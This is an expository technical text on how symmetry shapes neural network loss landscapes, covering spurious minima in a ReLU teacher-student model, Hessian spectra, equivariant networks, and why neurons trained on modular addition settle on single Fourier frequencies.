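The duplicated units in the previous section come from weight symmetry alone. If the task is symmetric too, group theory locates more critical points and describes them in more detail. The best-studied example is a student network of ReLU units learning a sum of identical ReLU units, one for each input. Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field have derived formulas for several infinite families of its critical points, including minima at which training gets stuck.

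### Permuting rows and columns

The input x has k components, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. With σ(z) = max(0, z), the outputs are

student: σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_k·x)

teacher: σ(x₁) + … + σ(x_k)

This is Saad and Solla's soft committee machine with a different activation. The student's vectors form the rows of a k × k matrix W, and the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, averaged over all possible inputs. The average covers every input, so no missing training examples can break the symmetry.

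Permuting the rows of W reorders the hidden units, which is a weight symmetry. Permuting the columns reorders the inputs, which is a task symmetry because neither the normal distribution nor the teacher's sum depends on their order. The identity matrix and all other permutation matrices have zero loss. Arjevani and Field (2021) proved in *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network* that no other W has zero loss.

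Permuting only the rows of the identity matrix changes it, but applying the same permutation to the columns restores it. Its symmetries therefore include a full copy of S_k, the group of all permutations of k objects. The matrices that this group leaves unchanged have one number a on the diagonal and another number b everywhere else. If W has to be unchanged only by the permutations that keep the last index in place, it can contain five different numbers: a and b in the upper-left block, one for the rest of the last column, one for the rest of the last row, and one for the corner. If the indices are instead split into two sets of at least two, and W has to be unchanged only by permutations within each set, it can contain six. These counts do not depend on k. For k = 20, restricting the search for critical points to one of these fixed subspaces reduces 400 unknowns to two, five or six.

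In 2018 Safran and Shamir had shown that, for k from 6 to 20, this loss has spurious minima, meaning local minima that are not global. At larger k, more than half of gradient descent runs ended at one. The weights at these minima had visible patterns, which *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* identified as symmetry under large subgroups of S_k. In its experiments, the patterns depended on the target's symmetry. When half of the teacher's units had double weight, which reduces the symmetry to permutations within each half, the minima found by training were symmetric under large subgroups of this smaller group. Inputs drawn uniformly from a cube gave the same structure as normal inputs, but some other settings did not.

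### Families of spurious minima

Even with five unknowns, the equations for a critical point are hard to solve directly. Arjevani and Field replaced the ReLU with max((1 − λ)z, z), which is linear at λ = 0 and becomes the ReLU at λ = 1. At λ = 0 the student fits the teacher whenever each column of W sums to 1, so the critical points form a large flat set. Only some of them continue along a smooth path to a critical point at λ = 1. The starting points of these paths satisfy simpler equations and are close to the corresponding critical points at λ = 1.

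In the restricted problem k is a parameter of the equations, while the number of unknowns stays the same. Arjevani and Field could therefore write each entry of W as a convergent power series in 1/√k whose coefficients do not depend on k. In one family the leading terms are as follows:

| Entries of W | Value for large k |
|---|---|
| Diagonal, except the last entry | 1 |
| Last column, except the last entry | 2/k |
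| Last row, except the last entry | 4/(πk) |
| Last diagonal entry | −1 |
| All others | 0 |

The student has learned k − 1 of the teacher's units almost correctly, but its last unit points the wrong way. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, flipping that unit removes the linear term x_k from the output. To compensate, each of the other units adds (2/k)x_k to its own input. Each is active for about half of all inputs, so together they restore about x_k. The number of active units fluctuates by about √k/2, so the correction has a relative error of about 1/√k and the squared error is of order 1/k.

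The other families differ in how many units have flipped. Arjevani and Field, in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to students whose output weights also change during training. They listed these families, all of which are minima once k is at least 9:

| Flipped units | Loss for large k | Copies under row and column permutations |
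|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 0 | k! |
| 1 | 0.297/k | k · k! |
| 2 | 0.595/k | k(k − 1)/2 · k! |
| 3 | 0.892/k | k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 · k! |
| k − 2 | 0.182 | k(k − 1)/2 · k! |
| k − 1 | 0.182 | k · k! |
| k | 0.182 | k! |

The exact coefficient for one flipped unit is ½ − 2/π², and it is two or three times as large for two or three flipped units. When nearly all the units have flipped, the loss instead tends to ½ − 1/π. The missing linear term is then close to the sum of all the inputs, whose typical size is √k, so a relative error of 1/√k leaves an absolute error that does not shrink as k grows.

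The series are also defined for non-integer k, so they can be used to find the value of k at which a family of critical points changes type. The critical points with one flipped unit are saddles for small k and become minima at k ≈ 5.71. This is consistent with Safran and Shamir's spurious minima, which begin at k = 6, the next whole number.

The formulas do not determine which minimum training will reach. Under Xavier initialisation, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/k, gradient descent found minima whose loss falls like 1/k but not those whose loss stays near 0.182. The reason is unknown. Arjevani and Field showed in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the expected initial loss lies between 0.36k and 0.68k, which is above 0.182, so a low starting loss does not explain why training misses the worse minima. The number of copies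 may indicate how likely training is to reach a family, but basins of attraction can differ greatly in size.

### Curvature at good and bad minima

The irreps of a critical point's symmetry group determine how its curvatures repeat. If W keeps all of S_k, the k² directions in which it can change split into the following parts:

- Two copies of the trivial irrep, on which every permutation acts as the identity. These are changes to a and b.
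- Three copies of the standard irrep, which consists of lists of k numbers that sum to zero and has dimension k − 1.
- One irrep of dimension (k − 1)(k − 2)/2, consisting of the antisymmetric matrices whose rows sum to zero.
- One irrep of dimension k(k − 3)/2, consisting of the symmetric matrices with zeros on the diagonal whose rows sum to zero.

An irrep that occurs m times contributes at most m distinct curvatures, so there are at most 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 in total, however large k is. If one unit has flipped, the symmetry group is smaller, so there can be up to 12.

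Arjevani and Field calculated the curvatures from the power series. When the output weights are trained as well, and all equal 1 at the minimum, the Hessian has k² + k eigenvalues:

| Curvature for large k | Number of directions | Number for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | k | 20 |
| ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09 | (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 | 171 |
| ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 | k − 1 | 19 |
| ¼ | k − 1 | 19 |
| ¼ + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.41 | k(k − 3)/2 | 170 |
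| about k/4 | k | 20 |
| about k/π | 1 | 1 |

The zero curvatures come from the ReLU's rescaling symmetry. Most of the other curvatures are small and constant, while k + 1 of them grow with k. Researchers have seen similar spectra in many trained networks, with most values near zero and a few large outliers.

The table holds for the global minimum and for every spurious family, up to corrections of order 1/√k. Some researchers think trained networks generalise because noisy gradient descent tends to settle in minima with low curvature. In this model, such a tendency could not separate the good minima from the bad ones to leading order, because their curvatures are the same at that order.

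### Adding units to the student

Safran and Shamir had also found that gradient descent gets stuck less often if the student has more units than the teacher. Arjevani and Field explained part of this by tracking how the curvatures changed as they added units to the student, this time with its output weights fixed at 1.

One extra unit turns the minima with all units flipped into strict saddles. The negative curvature belongs to a copy of the standard irrep, so it appears in k − 1 independent directions at once. For large k its value is

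¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075.

This is very weak. Under gradient flow, a small displacement takes about 130 units of time to grow by a factor of e, while displacements in directions with curvature 0.09 shrink by the same factor in about 11 units. Training could therefore spend a long time near this saddle even though it is no longer a minimum.

The less symmetric minima need more extra units before they become saddles. With one extra unit, the family with a single flipped unit still consists of minima from k = 8 onwards, although its smallest curvature in the standard irrep falls to 0.023. With two extra units, it consists of saddles. To prove this, Arjevani and Field looked only at changes to the last two rows of W. The Hessian restricted to these changes has an eigenvalue of about −0.12, and the smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian can't be larger than that. The family with k − 1 flipped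 units changes from minima to saddles in the same way.

The loss at the critical point changes little as extra units are added. For one flipped unit, its leading term falls from 0.297/k to 0.267/k with one extra unit and stays at 0.267/k with two. So the extra units help by creating a path away from the point along which the loss decreases.

The limited experiments agree with this. Safran and Shamir found spurious minima with one extra unit, but none with two for k up to 20. However, the proofs cover only families with at most one index set apart, and families with two or more flipped units may need more than two extra units. The narrower network's critical points also persist in the wider one as flat sets, but the curvature results concern only the isolated critical points that appear alongside them.

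These critical points also exist when the teacher is only nearly symmetric. For a given k, they have no zero curvature when the output weights are fixed, so a slight change in the teacher's weights moves each critical point slightly and leaves its number of negative curvatures unchanged. This may hold only for a small range of teachers, particularly where a curvature is as close to zero as −0.0075.

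### Why nearby critical points keep some symmetry

Symmetric criticality shows that symmetric critical points exist, but it doesn't explain why training keeps ending at them. In 2024 Arjevani proved that if an invariant function has a symmetric critical point c, the critical points adjacent to c generically break the symmetry of c but often keep a large part of it. "Generically" means for an open and dense set of invariant functions, so an arbitrarily small change to the function can remove any exception.

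The proof follows curves along which the gradient of the function f points directly towards or away from c. Points on these curves satisfy

∂f/∂x_i · (x_j − c_j) = ∂f/∂x_j · (x_i − c_i) for all i and j.

Every critical point of f satisfies this condition, because both sides are zero. For the two-variable function h introduced earlier, with c at the origin, the condition simplifies to xy(x² − y²) = 0. Its solutions are the two axes and the two diagonals. They form eight arcs from the origin, each passing through one of the other eight critical points. A critical point on an arc has at least the symmetry of the arc.

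A generic function of d variables without symmetry has 2d such arcs, each starting along an eigenvector of the Hessian. If the function is invariant under all permutations of its variables, then for each arc the variables can be divided into two blocks so that permuting variables within a block leaves the arc unchanged. One block can be empty, and the arc then keeps the full symmetry, so a neighbouring critical point does not always break it. For functions of a k × k matrix that are invariant when its rows and columns are permuted together, the possible symmetries of the arcs include those of the ReLU student's minima with one flipped unit.

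The theorem applies only near a symmetric critical point. Far from one, a symmetric loss can have critical points with no symmetry. To construct an example, one can take any point that no symmetry leaves in place, add a small smooth dip to the function there, and copy the dip everywhere the symmetries move that point. The resulting function is invariant but has asymmetric minima, which remain after small invariant changes to the function. The symmetry of the minima that training finds is therefore partly an empirical question.

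Schneider (2025), in *Ubiquitous Symmetry at Critical Points Across Diverse Optimization Landscapes*, tested whether the pattern extends beyond neural networks by running gradient descent and Newton's method on four other kinds of symmetric function. One kind assigns a number to each point of a projective space over a finite field, and two others assign a number to each vertex of a graph. In all three, every critical point Schneider found had some symmetry. On the graph of the octahedron, which has 48 symmetries, gradient descent always ended with all six values equal or with one of them different. Newton's method, which can also converge to saddles, found less symmetric points, but all of them had at least two of the 48 symmetries.

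The exceptions came from a system of particles in a plane that attract and repel one another. With four particles, two of the eight critical points had no permutation symmetry, and neither was a minimum. In this problem a permutation leaves the configuration unchanged only if some particles coincide, so a square of four separate particles would count as asymmetric. Schneider therefore proposed a broader measure, which counts the permutations that preserve the strength of every pairwise interaction. By this measure the two exceptions are also symmetric. The survey covers only small systems and the points that the two algorithms reached, so it could have missed asymmetric minima with narrow basins of attraction.

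### Repeated curvatures without symmetric weights

In deeper networks the weights can lose their symmetry while the Hessian keeps many of its repeated eigenvalues. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, argues that weight symmetries therefore can't account for the Hessian spectra of trained networks. A symmetry that leaves a critical point unchanged must also leave the Hessian there unchanged, but a symmetry of the Hessian need not leave the point unchanged. For example, the sum of the products v_i v_j over all pairs of n variables has the same Hessian everywhere, so one eigenvalue occurs n − 1 times even at points whose coordinates all differ.

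Something similar happens when a network with three layers of weights learns the sum of ReLU units. Suppose its first weight matrix is the identity, its output weights are all 1, its biases are zero, and its middle matrix M is any matrix of positive numbers whose columns each sum to 1. The first hidden layer outputs σ(x), which is never negative, so the second ReLU has no effect and the network matches the teacher exactly. A typical M has no symmetry under permutations or rescalings of the hidden units. Even so, for k = 10 the Hessian has 120 zero eigenvalues out of 231, and 71 of the others take only two different values. The remaining 40 depend on how length is measured in weight space. They take at most eight values if the measure respects the permutation symmetry of the task, but with ordinary length a typical M makes some of the equal ones differ.

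At zero loss, the Hessian depends only on the output's first-order response to small changes in the weights. A change in the first matrix has the same first-order effect whatever M is, because M's columns sum to 1. Changes in M and in the output weights affect this response only through k numbers, which multiply σ(x₁), …, σ(x_k). Permuting the inputs together with these numbers leaves the response the same, and the distribution of the inputs is also symmetric. The Hessian therefore has the symmetry shared by the response and the data, even though M does not.

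For ordinary networks, Arjevani proposes first changing the architecture or the data slightly to reach a nearby reference case in which the combined symmetry is exact. Returning to the original case breaks the symmetry and splits each repeated eigenvalue into a cluster. Arjevani applied this idea to an earlier experimental finding that the number of large outliers in a classifier's spectrum roughly matches the number of classes. The analysis considered a classifier for data drawn from k normal distributions with random centres, and took as the reference case the nearest set of centres at right angles to one another. In that case, symmetry forces an eigenvalue to repeat k − 1 times, and moving the centres back splits it into k − 1 separate outliers.

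The evidence is strongest for small networks at minima with explicit formulas, where Arjevani can calculate the whole spectrum. It is weaker for real data, which rarely have exact symmetries. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, permutations of the ten digits act as approximate symmetries of the hidden features. The eigenvalues fall into narrow bands when lengths in weight space are measured in a way that respects these symmetries, but with ordinary lengths the bands spread out into clusters. Arjevani constructed the symmetry's action from the trained network's features and partly fitted it to them, so the bands are not an independent prediction. Clustered curvatures also occur at weights with no symmetry, so in studies of plateaus and grokking they are poor evidence that training is near a symmetric point.

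### Networks with the symmetry built in

If a task is known to be symmetric, one can restrict the network to equivariant layers. For a layer in which the same permutations act on k inputs and k hidden units, this leaves exactly the matrices with one value, a, on the diagonal and one value, b, everywhere else. The restriction excludes most wrong solutions, but it can also leave training stuck behind a loss barrier that separates it from a correct one.

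*A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) traced such barriers to weight symmetries that the restriction hides. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output of the unrestricted network, but it usually makes an equivariant matrix non-equivariant. The swap is therefore not a symmetry of the restricted network, though it still affects the loss there. On the line a = b, all the hidden units in the layer are identical. Gradient flow keeps them identical, so training can't cross the line.

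In an unrestricted network such a barrier does no harm, because swapping the two units maps one side to the other and both contain equally good solutions. In the equivariant network the two sides can be genuinely different. Xie and Smidt proved that a restricted network has at least two minima if it satisfies these conditions:

- The barrier has one dimension fewer than the space of restricted weights.
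- The restricted loss has a minimum away from the barrier.
- The loss increases outwards everywhere on some large sphere.
- No critical point has zero curvature in any direction.

If no remaining symmetry relates the two minima, one of them can be spurious. But when two whole blocks of hidden units become copies of each other, swapping the blocks preserves the restriction, so the two sides are equivalent.

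This also helps explain the minimum in Arjevani and Field's model where all units are flipped. The identity matrix has a − b = 1, while the flipped solution has a = −1 + 2/k and b = 2/k to leading order, so a − b is about −1. The two lie on opposite sides of the barrier a = b.

Xie and Smidt used a two-layer ReLU network with five inputs, three of which could be permuted, and a teacher with random equivariant weights. They set all the student's weights to the teacher's except a and b, and calculated the exact loss over normally distributed inputs, which had two distinct minima. When they trained the student from a grid of starting values, only one of two regions led to the global minimum. The boundary between the regions was curved when they trained a and b directly. Because there are twice as many off-diagonal entries as diagonal ones, equal steps in a and b change the matrix by different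 amounts. After they rescaled the diagonal parameter to correct for this, the boundary remained but became a straight line that coincided with the barrier.

They then trained the student to the spurious minimum, removed the restriction so that every weight could change separately, and continued training. The Hessian of the unrestricted loss had a negative eigenvalue there, so the minimum had become a saddle. The loss fell as the weights left the equivariant subspace, and the violation of equivariance rose and then returned to zero. The final weights were the teacher's with the hidden units in a different order. They were equivariant again, but with the symmetry permuting the hidden units differently. The spurious minimum had been close to the good side of another equivariant subspace, which the student could reach only by temporarily breaking the symmetry.

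Removing the restriction does not always help, and Xie and Smidt have no general rule for when it does. In Arjevani and Field's model, for example, the solution with all units flipped is also a minimum of the unrestricted loss when k ≥ 6, so training would stay there even after the weights were freed. Adding one hidden unit would turn that minimum into a saddle.

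## Modular addition with the full table: why neurons settle on single frequencies

In modular addition, the clearest regularity is in the individual hidden units, or neurons. A trained neuron's incoming weights, plotted against the p possible inputs, usually form a wave with a single frequency. These waves are the irreps of the cyclic group, so representation theory gives the list of possible features, but it does not by itself explain why a neuron ends up with one of them instead of a mixture. Most of the theory on this question assumes training on the full table, which makes the relabelling symmetry exact.

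### The trigonometric algorithm

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition, including addition modulo 113. The embeddings placed the inputs on circles. On the circle for frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. The network combined the coordinates of a and b using the identities

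cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y,

which give the position of a + b on the same circle. It then gave each answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

If p is prime, this reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as multiplying complex numbers, since the product of e^(2πika/p) and e^(2πikb/p) is e^(2πik(a+b)/p).

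With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its closest competitors. For p = 113 and k = 1, it scores 1 and the two neighbouring answers score 0.998. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. If all (p − 1)/2 frequencies contribute equally, the right answer scores (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer scores −½. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the transformers used between three and eight frequencies.

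Zhong and colleagues later found networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies at a distance |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| from the centre, so the signal is weak when the points for a and b are on nearly opposite sides. They called this method the "pizza" and the angle-adding method, which uses the same waves, the "clock".

### Addition as a convolution

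The inputs are one-hot, meaning that the network receives the number a as a list e_a of p entries with a 1 at position a and zeros elsewhere. The convolution of two such lists f and g is

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ_a f(a) g(c − a),

with c − a taken modulo p. Convolving e_a with e_b gives e_(a+b), so modular addition of one-hot inputs is a convolution. The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so the frequency-k component of the answer depends only on the frequency-k components of the inputs. The Fourier basis is essentially the only one that separates all convolutions in this way, which makes it a natural choice for a network built from matrix multiplications.

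Rohin Shah objected that this argument would also predict Fourier features for ordinary addition, since adding one-hot numbers without wrapping around is also a convolution. Shah expected, on limited evidence, that a network trained on ordinary addition would instead turn each one-hot list back into a magnitude and add the magnitudes. The relabelling symmetry does distinguish the two tasks, because ordinary addition of the numbers from 0 to n has no shift symmetry. A shift pushes some numbers out of the range, so only simple relabellings remain, such as reversing the order.

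The convolution argument also does not explain why each neuron has a single frequency, since a network could compute the same function with neurons that each mix several frequencies.

### An energy function for one neuron

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derived a function that a single neuron's weights ascend early in training. The neuron has incoming weights u_a for the first input and v_b for the second, so its activation on the table entry (a, b) is σ(u_a + v_b). Its outgoing weight to answer c is q_c. The vector w lists all 2p incoming weights. Each row of the matrix X encodes one table entry as two one-hot inputs, so σ(Xw) lists the neuron's activations over the table. The matrix Y holds the one-hot correct answers, and Ỹ is Y with each column's average subtracted.

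If the outgoing weights start close to zero, the network's output is also close to zero and the error is simply Ỹ. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the outgoing weights then grow as

q ≈ t Ỹᵀσ(Xw).

Meanwhile, the incoming weights follow the gradient of qᵀỸᵀσ(Xw) with q held fixed. Substituting the formula for q shows that this gradient is t times the gradient of

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖².

To this order, a neuron's gradient does not depend on the other neurons' weights, so each neuron independently climbs the same energy function. Tian shows that a similar signal can also appear after the output layer has fitted the training data, which matters for grokking.

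The energy has a simple meaning. Let s_c be the neuron's total activation over the p table entries whose answer is c, and let s̄ be the average of these totals. Then

E(w) = ½ Σ_c (s_c − s̄)²,

so the energy is high when the neuron is much more active for some answers than for others.

Tian proved that, with the squared activation σ(x) = x², incoming weights of total length 1 and the full table, every local maximum of E lies in a single irrep (or in a pair of complex-conjugate irreps, which for modular addition is one frequency). The calculation for odd p is short. Expanding the square gives

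(u_a + v_b)² = u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b.

Among the entries with a given answer, each a and each b occurs exactly once, so the first two terms add the same total, 1, for every answer. The last term adds a convolution, and s_c = 1 + 2(u ∗ v)(c). Let A_k and B_k be the shares of the squared length of w that lie in frequency k of u and of v. Taking the Fourier transform gives

E = p (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …),

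with one term for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies and no terms that mix them. For a given total share C_k = A_k + B_k, the product is largest when the two parts are equal, which gives E = (p/4)(C₁² + C₂² + …). Moving weight from a weaker frequency to a stronger one always raises this sum of squares. The only local maxima therefore have all their weight in one frequency, divided equally between the two inputs.

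Each maximum has height p/4. Tian gives p/16 because the proof omits the factor of 2 in the term 2u_a v_b. Restoring it multiplies the energy by 4 everywhere, so the maxima do not move. For even p, the wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has twice the energy of the others.

Symmetric criticality also locates these points. E depends only on the sizes of the waves, so changing the phase of any one frequency or flipping the sign of the constant part of u or v leaves it the same. The weights unchanged by these moves at every frequency except k are exactly those containing only frequency k. They form a fixed subspace, so a critical point of the energy within it is critical among all weights of length 1. This extra symmetry is specific to the squared activation. With a ReLU, the task is still symmetric under shifts of the inputs, but a shift changes the phases of all the frequencies together,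 and its fixed subspaces do not isolate one frequency.

### The energy for p = 7

With p = 7 there are 14 incoming weights and three frequencies. The maxima for frequency k have the form

u_a = cos(2πka/7 + φ)/√7 and v_b = cos(2πkb/7 + χ)/√7,

and the total activation for answer c is 1 + cos(2πkc/7 + φ + χ). If both phases are zero, the totals are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
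| k = 1 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.62 |
| k = 2 | 2.00 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| k = 3 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.10 |

The rows contain the same numbers in different orders. This reflects another symmetry of the task: if a + b = c modulo 7, then ma + mb = mc modulo 7 for any m. When p is prime, these multiplications can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency is special in the task itself.

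Other ways of using the same total weight give less energy:

| Incoming weights | Energy |
|---|---|
| One frequency | 1.75 |
| Two frequencies in equal amounts | 0.88 |
| Three frequencies in equal amounts | 0.58 |
| Only u₀ and v₀, equal to each other | 0.43 |
| All 14 weights equal | 0 |

The fourth neuron responds most strongly to the entry (0, 0), so it is close to memorising that entry. It has about a quarter of the energy of a single-frequency neuron. The equal mixture of two frequencies is a saddle of the energy, since shifting weight towards either frequency increases the energy.

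The phases φ and χ can take any values without changing the energy, so each maximum is a two-dimensional surface. Tian's theorem requires v to be u in reverse order, up to sign, which ties the two phases together and so describes only part of the surface. The energy falls in the other 11 directions on the sphere of unit-length weights, with curvature −14 in one and −7 in ten. To move from one frequency's surface to another's, a neuron would have to pass through lower energy.

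With a linear activation, the total for every answer is Σ_a u_a + Σ_b v_b, so the energy is zero for all weights and has no gradient to follow. For the same reason, adding a linear term to the squared activation does not change the energy.

### A maximum of the energy is not a maximum of the loss

When the weights are near zero, a neuron lowers the loss by approximately Σ_c q_c(s_c − s̄). For a fixed length of q, the largest possible reduction is ‖q‖√(2E). A neuron of a given size therefore lowers the loss most when its incoming weights maximise the energy E, and gradient descent on the loss moves them toward higher E. At a maximum of the energy, the gradient of the loss is not zero, because increasing the outgoing weights lowers the loss further. The relevant critical point of the loss is the origin, where all the weights are zero, and the energy describes the directions in which neurons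 leave it.

Tian also asked whether neurons at these maxima are enough to solve the task. With complex weights, 2p − 2 such neurons can reproduce the full table exactly, which is 12 neurons for p = 7, compared with 49 if each neuron memorised one entry. The proof fails for real weights if v must be u in reverse, because the activations then contain cos(2πk(a + b)/p) but never the matching sine, without which the network cannot distinguish a sum from its negative. If φ and χ can vary separately, eight real neurons per frequency are enough, or 24 in total for p = 7, and all of them are at maxima of the energy.

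### Phase alignment and competition between frequencies

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 entries of the table for p = 23. They used cross-entropy loss and gave both inputs the same incoming weights (u = v). After training, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights were close to cosine waves of the same frequency, and all 11 frequencies occurred across the network. The phase ψ of each neuron's outgoing wave was twice the phase φ of its incoming wave.

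Tian's derivation explains this relation. The outgoing weights grow in proportion to s_c − s̄, a cosine whose phase is the sum of the two incoming phases. When the inputs have separate weights, the outgoing phase should therefore be φ + χ, as *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports for trained ReLU networks.

In those networks the incoming weights were nearly binary square waves instead of smooth cosines. A square wave of frequency k also contains frequencies 3k, 5k and so on. He et al. saw a milder form of this when they started ReLU neurons at a single frequency k. Small amounts of 3k and 5k appeared in the incoming weights, and small amounts of 2k and 3k in the outgoing weights. They proved that, for large p, the gradient towards the r-th multiple of k is of order 1/r² times the gradient along k.

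To explain how one frequency comes to dominate, He and colleagues analysed gradient flow with the squared activation. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and each frequency in each neuron evolves independently. If α and β are the sizes of its incoming and outgoing waves and D = 2φ − ψ is the misalignment of their phases, then

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

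The phases rotate until D is zero. If α and β both start at κ, the quantity (β/κ)(2β²/κ² − 1) sin D stays constant, so sin D shrinks as β grows. When β reaches 3.7κ, sin D is about a hundredth of its starting value. Neurons can therefore align their phases while their weights are still small.

Once the phases agree, α approaches √2 β, and β obeys dβ/dt = 2pβ². Its solution is

β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t),

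which grows faster than an exponential. Suppose that one frequency starts this stage 10 per cent larger than another. When it has grown 100-fold, the other has grown only 10-fold, so the ratio between them has increased from 1.1 to 11. With exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. The time this growth takes, about 1/(2pβ₀), is inversely proportional to the starting size. This is the same law as for the chain of three weights, and for the same reason, since with a squared activation the output is a product of three weights and the origin is a degenerate saddle.

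The initial weights therefore decide which frequency a neuron learns, which He and colleagues call a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that if all of a neuron's frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest initial misalignment outgrows the rest with high probability. In their experiments, frequencies that started larger also had an advantage. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency neurons and phase alignment for a generalised modular addition in which each frequency is a tuple of numbers.

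The theory treats the squared activation, while the main experiments use ReLU, partly because the squared activation trains badly. Neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned outgrow the others and dominate the output. A test by He and colleagues suggests that the two cases are still closely related. When they changed only the activation function of the trained ReLU network, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x², x⁴ or the exponential, but fell to about 4 per cent, chance level for 23 answers, with x or x³. A ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases.

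A single ReLU neuron can fail to settle on one frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) studied one neuron trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. In the counterexample, the neuron starts active on a single entry, and its outgoing weight to the right answer is lower than the others. Gradient flow then reduces the activation until, after a finite time, the neuron is inactive on the whole table and stops changing. Apart from their constant parts, its weights are a spike at one number, which contains all (p − 1)/2 frequencies equally. In a second case, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron stays active but memorises one entry, and its weights again spread evenly over the frequencies.

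Both outcomes have positive probability under random initialisation for every prime p ≥ 5, but Memana does not estimate these probabilities. When p is large, a neuron with random weights is very unlikely to be active on exactly one of the p² entries. The counterexamples also need an activation function that is exactly zero for negative inputs. The question remains open for smooth, always positive activation functions such as softplus.

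### How many neurons produce one answer

One neuron's scores are a poor guide to the sum. With the squared activation and aligned phases, a neuron of frequency k contributes to answer c, on the input (a, b), an amount proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)],

where ω = 2πk/p. Only the first term in the bracket points to the right answer, and it is also the only one that does not depend on the neuron's phase φ. If the neurons of each frequency have evenly spread phases, as He and colleagues found in wide networks, the other two terms cancel in the sum. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting.

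The factor in front of the bracket, ½ + ½ cos(ω(a − b)), does not cancel. Multiplying it by the first term produces smaller waves that peak at 2a and 2b. When all frequencies contribute equally, the network's score is therefore high at a + b, half as high at 2a and 2b, and flat elsewhere. For p = 23, a = 2 and b = 5, the main peak is at 7 and the false peaks are at 4 and 10. Larger weights increase all these differences, so the probability of the right answer can get arbitrarily close to 1.

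To measure how much this depends on variety among the neurons, He and colleagues constructed networks with 128 neurons of fixed size. With evenly spread phases, the loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.60 for two, 0.03 for four and below 10⁻¹³ for all 11. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing at random (ln 23 ≈ 3.14). Single-frequency neurons therefore give good accuracy only when the network has a balanced collection of them.

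### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues explain the same features by the solution that training ends at. The margin on a table entry is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and a network's margin is the smallest of these over the table. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so networks have to be compared at the same total weight size. They studied networks with one hidden layer, the squared activation and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. They proved that in every such network with the largest possible margin on the full table, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. Networks without these properties can also fit the whole table, but their margins are smaller.

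An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues connects this to training. If the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights, the margin of its global minima, after rescaling the weights to a fixed size, approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks to zero. Neither theorem guarantees that gradient descent finds a global minimum. In Morwani and colleagues' test with p = 71 and the squared activation, the margin did approach the predicted maximum. However, their penalty summed the cubes of the neurons' lengths, rather than the squares as in ordinary weight decay.

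Both explanations rest on the same maximisation problem. The proof by Morwani et al. replaces the smallest margin with an average over the table, weighted equally because the table is symmetric. This average separates into one problem per neuron, which is to maximise Σ_c q_c(s_c − s̄) for weights of a given size. Choosing the best outgoing weights turns this into maximising √E, where E is Tian's energy, so the solutions are the maxima of E. He et al. noticed the same link starting from the loss, since cross-entropy is approximately a constant minus the average margin when the weights are small.

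So the agreement between the two theories on single-frequency neurons is not independent confirmation. The energy and the competition between frequencies describe how a neuron reaches a frequency and why its starting weights matter, but they hold only while the weights are small. The margin theorem describes the best complete network, in which every frequency is present, but not the path or duration of training.

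### What trained networks contain

McCracken and colleagues tested whether neurons settle on single frequencies in a much wider range of networks. They trained multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) and transformers, each with one to four layers, on prime and composite moduli. By default they used 90 per cent of the table, so the relabelling symmetry was only approximate. In networks with one layer, a single wave fitted the great majority of neurons well. In perceptrons of every depth, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted sums of waves preserved full test accuracy over a wide range of training settings.

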